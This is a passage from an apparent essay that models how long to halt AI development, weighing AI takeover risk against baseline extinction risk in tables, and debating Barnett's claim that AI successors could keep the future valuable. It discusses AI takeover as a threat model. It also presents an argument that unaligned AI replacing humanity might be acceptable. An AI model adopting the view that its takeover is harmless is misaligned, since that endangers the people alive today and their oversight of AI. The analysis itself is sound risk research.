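Suppose that humanity faces a baseline risk of h a year until a successful launch, which ends that risk for good. As in Bostrom's model, AI risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r. If the launch comes after t years, the chance of survival is

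S(t) = e^(−h × t) × (1 − p), where p = p₀ × e^(−r × t)

One more year of waiting lowers AI risk by about r × p. It costs about h × (1 − p), the chance that another catastrophe happens that year and destroys a future in which the launch would have gone well. Waiting is worthwhile until the two are equal, which is when

p / (1 − p) = h / r

This is Bostrom's formula for people alive today, except that it uses humanity's yearly risk of extinction instead of each person's risk of death and sets no limit on how long humanity can survive after the launch.

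If AI risk starts at 20% and falls by 5% of its current level each year, the best time to launch depends on the baseline risk. Alexander's 50% a century, if all of it were existential, is a baseline risk of 0.69% a year. The best time to launch is then after about ten years, when AI risk has fallen to 12%. Waiting until then lowers the total chance of catastrophe from 20% to 18%. With a baseline of 0.1% a year, which is close to Ord's, the best time is after about 46 years, when AI risk has fallen to 2%, and waiting lowers the total chance from 20% to 6.4%.

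So even a very pessimistic view of a world without AI can justify a halt at least five times as long as the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain. Launching at once would be the best choice only if the baseline risk without AI were at least 1.25% a year, or about 71% a century.

The next table takes the AI risk estimate and the baseline from the same person or group, because people in the tournament who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and pandemics. It again assumes that AI risk falls at 5% a year.

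| Whose estimates | AI risk | Baseline risk a year | Best wait | Total risk after waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander, if all of the 50% is existential | 20% | 0.69% | 10 years | 18% |
| Alexander, if half of it is | 20% | 0.29% | 26 years | 12% |
| Ord | 10% | 0.09% | 34 years | 4.8% |
| Tournament experts | 3% | 0.04% | 27 years | 1.8% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.008% | 17 years | 0.30% |

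The recommended waits are similar even though the estimates of AI risk differ by a factor of fifty. This is because the wait depends on how AI risk compares with the baseline risk, and people who worry about one tend to worry about the other. But the benefit of waiting differs greatly, from about five percentage points of risk removed on Ord's figures to less than a tenth of a point on the superforecasters'. The side effects of a halt could easily cancel the smaller benefit.

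Long waits also require safety work to continue at the same pace for decades, and there is little evidence that it could. But much of the benefit of waiting comes early. With a 20% AI risk and a baseline of 0.1%, waiting ten years lowers the total risk to 13%, and waiting another 36 years lowers it by a further 6.6 points. Waiting ten years is therefore better than launching immediately under either Alexander's baseline or the lower one. The dispute over the baseline mainly affects what to do after those ten years.

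The rule assumes that a successful launch removes the entire baseline risk. If it removed only half of a 0.1% baseline, the best wait would grow from 46 years to about 60. Anyone who cites nuclear war or bioweapons as a reason to hurry therefore needs to explain how advanced AI would end those dangers.

### When a halt changes the risks

The calculation so far assumes that a halt adds no risk. Suppose instead that it makes war or other disasters more likely, raising the baseline risk from 0.1% to 0.3% a year for as long as it lasts. The best length for the halt then falls from 46 years to 25. With a 20% AI risk, the halt would have to raise the baseline risk above 1.25% a year before it was better not to halt at all.

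Some harms come all at once instead of building up year by year. Enforcing a halt might produce a permanent tyranny, or a secret programme might launch a dangerous system. On Alexander's figures, a ten-year halt is better than launching immediately only if the chance of such a catastrophe is below about 2.4%. With the 0.1% baseline, a 46-year halt is better as long as that chance is below about 14%. A higher baseline shortens the best halt and lowers the chance of catastrophe at which halting is still better than launching.

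A halt can also slow the safety work it is meant to make time for. The table shows how long it is best to wait at different rates of progress, assuming AI risk starts at 20%.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Baseline of 0.69% a year | Baseline of 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | 79 years |
| 5% | 10 years | 46 years |
| 10% | 11 years | 30 years |

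A halt is worth starting only if AI risk falls during it by more than about 2.8% a year with Alexander's baseline, or 0.4% with the lower baseline. If safety work reduces the risk by 5% a year, but researchers have nothing left to learn from existing models after five years, the best halt lasts five years with either baseline.

The baseline risk may also fall during a halt. Ord notes that several Covid-19 vaccines were ready within a year, when the previous record was ten years. He also has high hopes for germ-killing ultraviolet light and for sequencing all the genetic material in waste water, which could reveal a new disease before anyone feels ill. If measures like these halved a 0.1% baseline, the best wait would rise from 46 years to 60.

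Governments may still launch too early from humanity's point of view, because they also care about their own survival. A government that sees a 1% chance each year of its country's destruction would, by the same rule, launch when AI risk fell to about 17%. That would take less than four years, even if the baseline risk for humanity were only 0.1% a year.

### Whether AI successors would save the long-term future

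The waiting rule treats a failed launch as the loss of the whole future. Barnett (2026) disputes this in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave no intelligent life, whereas AI systems that killed everyone would still exist and could build a civilisation and settle the galaxy. Barnett calls this a replacement catastrophe. It would be terrible for the eight billion people alive today, but the long-term future could still be full of intelligent life. On this view, only present lives are at stake, and faster medical progress could save billions of them.

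Barnett adds that nobody can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years, and that people reject such predictions when they argue about housing or war. This is a good reason to distrust detailed forecasts of the far future. But extinction is unusual because it is permanent, and we don't have to know what humanity would do in a million years to know that extinction would prevent it.

David Denkenberger, who studies global catastrophes, replied that the argument works only if a future run by AI would be worth almost exactly as much as one run by humans. With so many lives at stake, a difference of one part in a billion would outweigh everyone alive today. Barnett answered that preventing an AI takeover now may only postpone it, which would gain only a short period of human control. Denkenberger accepted that humans would probably lose control eventually, but argued that even a tiny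 chance of keeping it would still make the stakes astronomical, provided a human future is significantly better.

That condition is the weak point in Denkenberger's reply. The human and AI futures will almost certainly differ in value, but the difference favours caution only if there is reason to expect the human future to be better. In a comment under an earlier essay, *The standard case for delaying AI*, Barnett argues that there is no such reason. He thinks an AI civilisation might be worth far more or far less than a human one, and he would suspend judgement until there is better evidence.

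Critics of another of Barnett's essays, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), gave reasons to expect less value from AI. One critic expects most future value to come from minds that deliberately try to create it, and very little to arise as a by-product of economic activity. Some humans already try to create such value and may come to agree as they think more about their values, whereas training could leave an AI system with strange and narrow aims. Barnett replied that happiness counts just as much when someone pursues it selfishly, and that AI systems learn from human writing and may share many moral ideas with us.

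It also matters whether the successors would be conscious. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett conceded that his argument is much weaker if alignment work makes future minds more likely to be conscious, though he wanted proof that it does. His 2026 essay dismisses the idea that only biological minds can matter. Dylan Richardson, a commenter on that essay, thinks this is overconfident. AI systems might have only brief moments of experience, or mostly suffer, and might never build a civilisation at all.

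Barnett's argument could change the result even if it is only partly right. If an AI takeover would destroy only a fraction of the future's value, we can multiply the 20% AI risk by that fraction before applying the waiting rule.

| Share of the future's value lost if AI takes over | Baseline of 0.69% a year | Baseline of 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10 years | 46 years |
| Half | Launch at once | 33 years |
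| A tenth | Launch at once | 5 months |
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once |

These waits are based only on the value of the long-term future, not on the lives that would be lost in a takeover. If AI successors are valuable, the waits are short because most of the other dangers would leave no successors. Some AI disasters would leave none either. Toby Tremlett, another commenter, pointed out that someone might use AI to make a bioweapon that kills everyone before AI systems can look after themselves. The AI would then stop too, because the power stations would fail. Barnett's argument applies to a takeover by AI that can survive without people, but not to the misuse of weaker systems.

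Even if only present lives are at stake, building AI as soon as possible isn't always best. Bostrom's formula for people alive today also gives a wait of about ten years, using the actual death rate of 0.75% a year and an AI risk that starts at 20% and falls by 5% of its value each year. Barnett would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one. The ten-year wait from Bostrom's formula lowers AI risk by about eight points, which falls between those two cases.

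Barnett favours speed mainly because he thinks the risk of extinction from AI is very low and a delay would hardly reduce it. He expects AI to become safer through use, as aircraft, lifts and anaesthetics did, and thinks a pause would interrupt this. Anyone who agrees that both p₀ and r in the waiting rule are close to zero should want an early launch, whatever they think about the far future.
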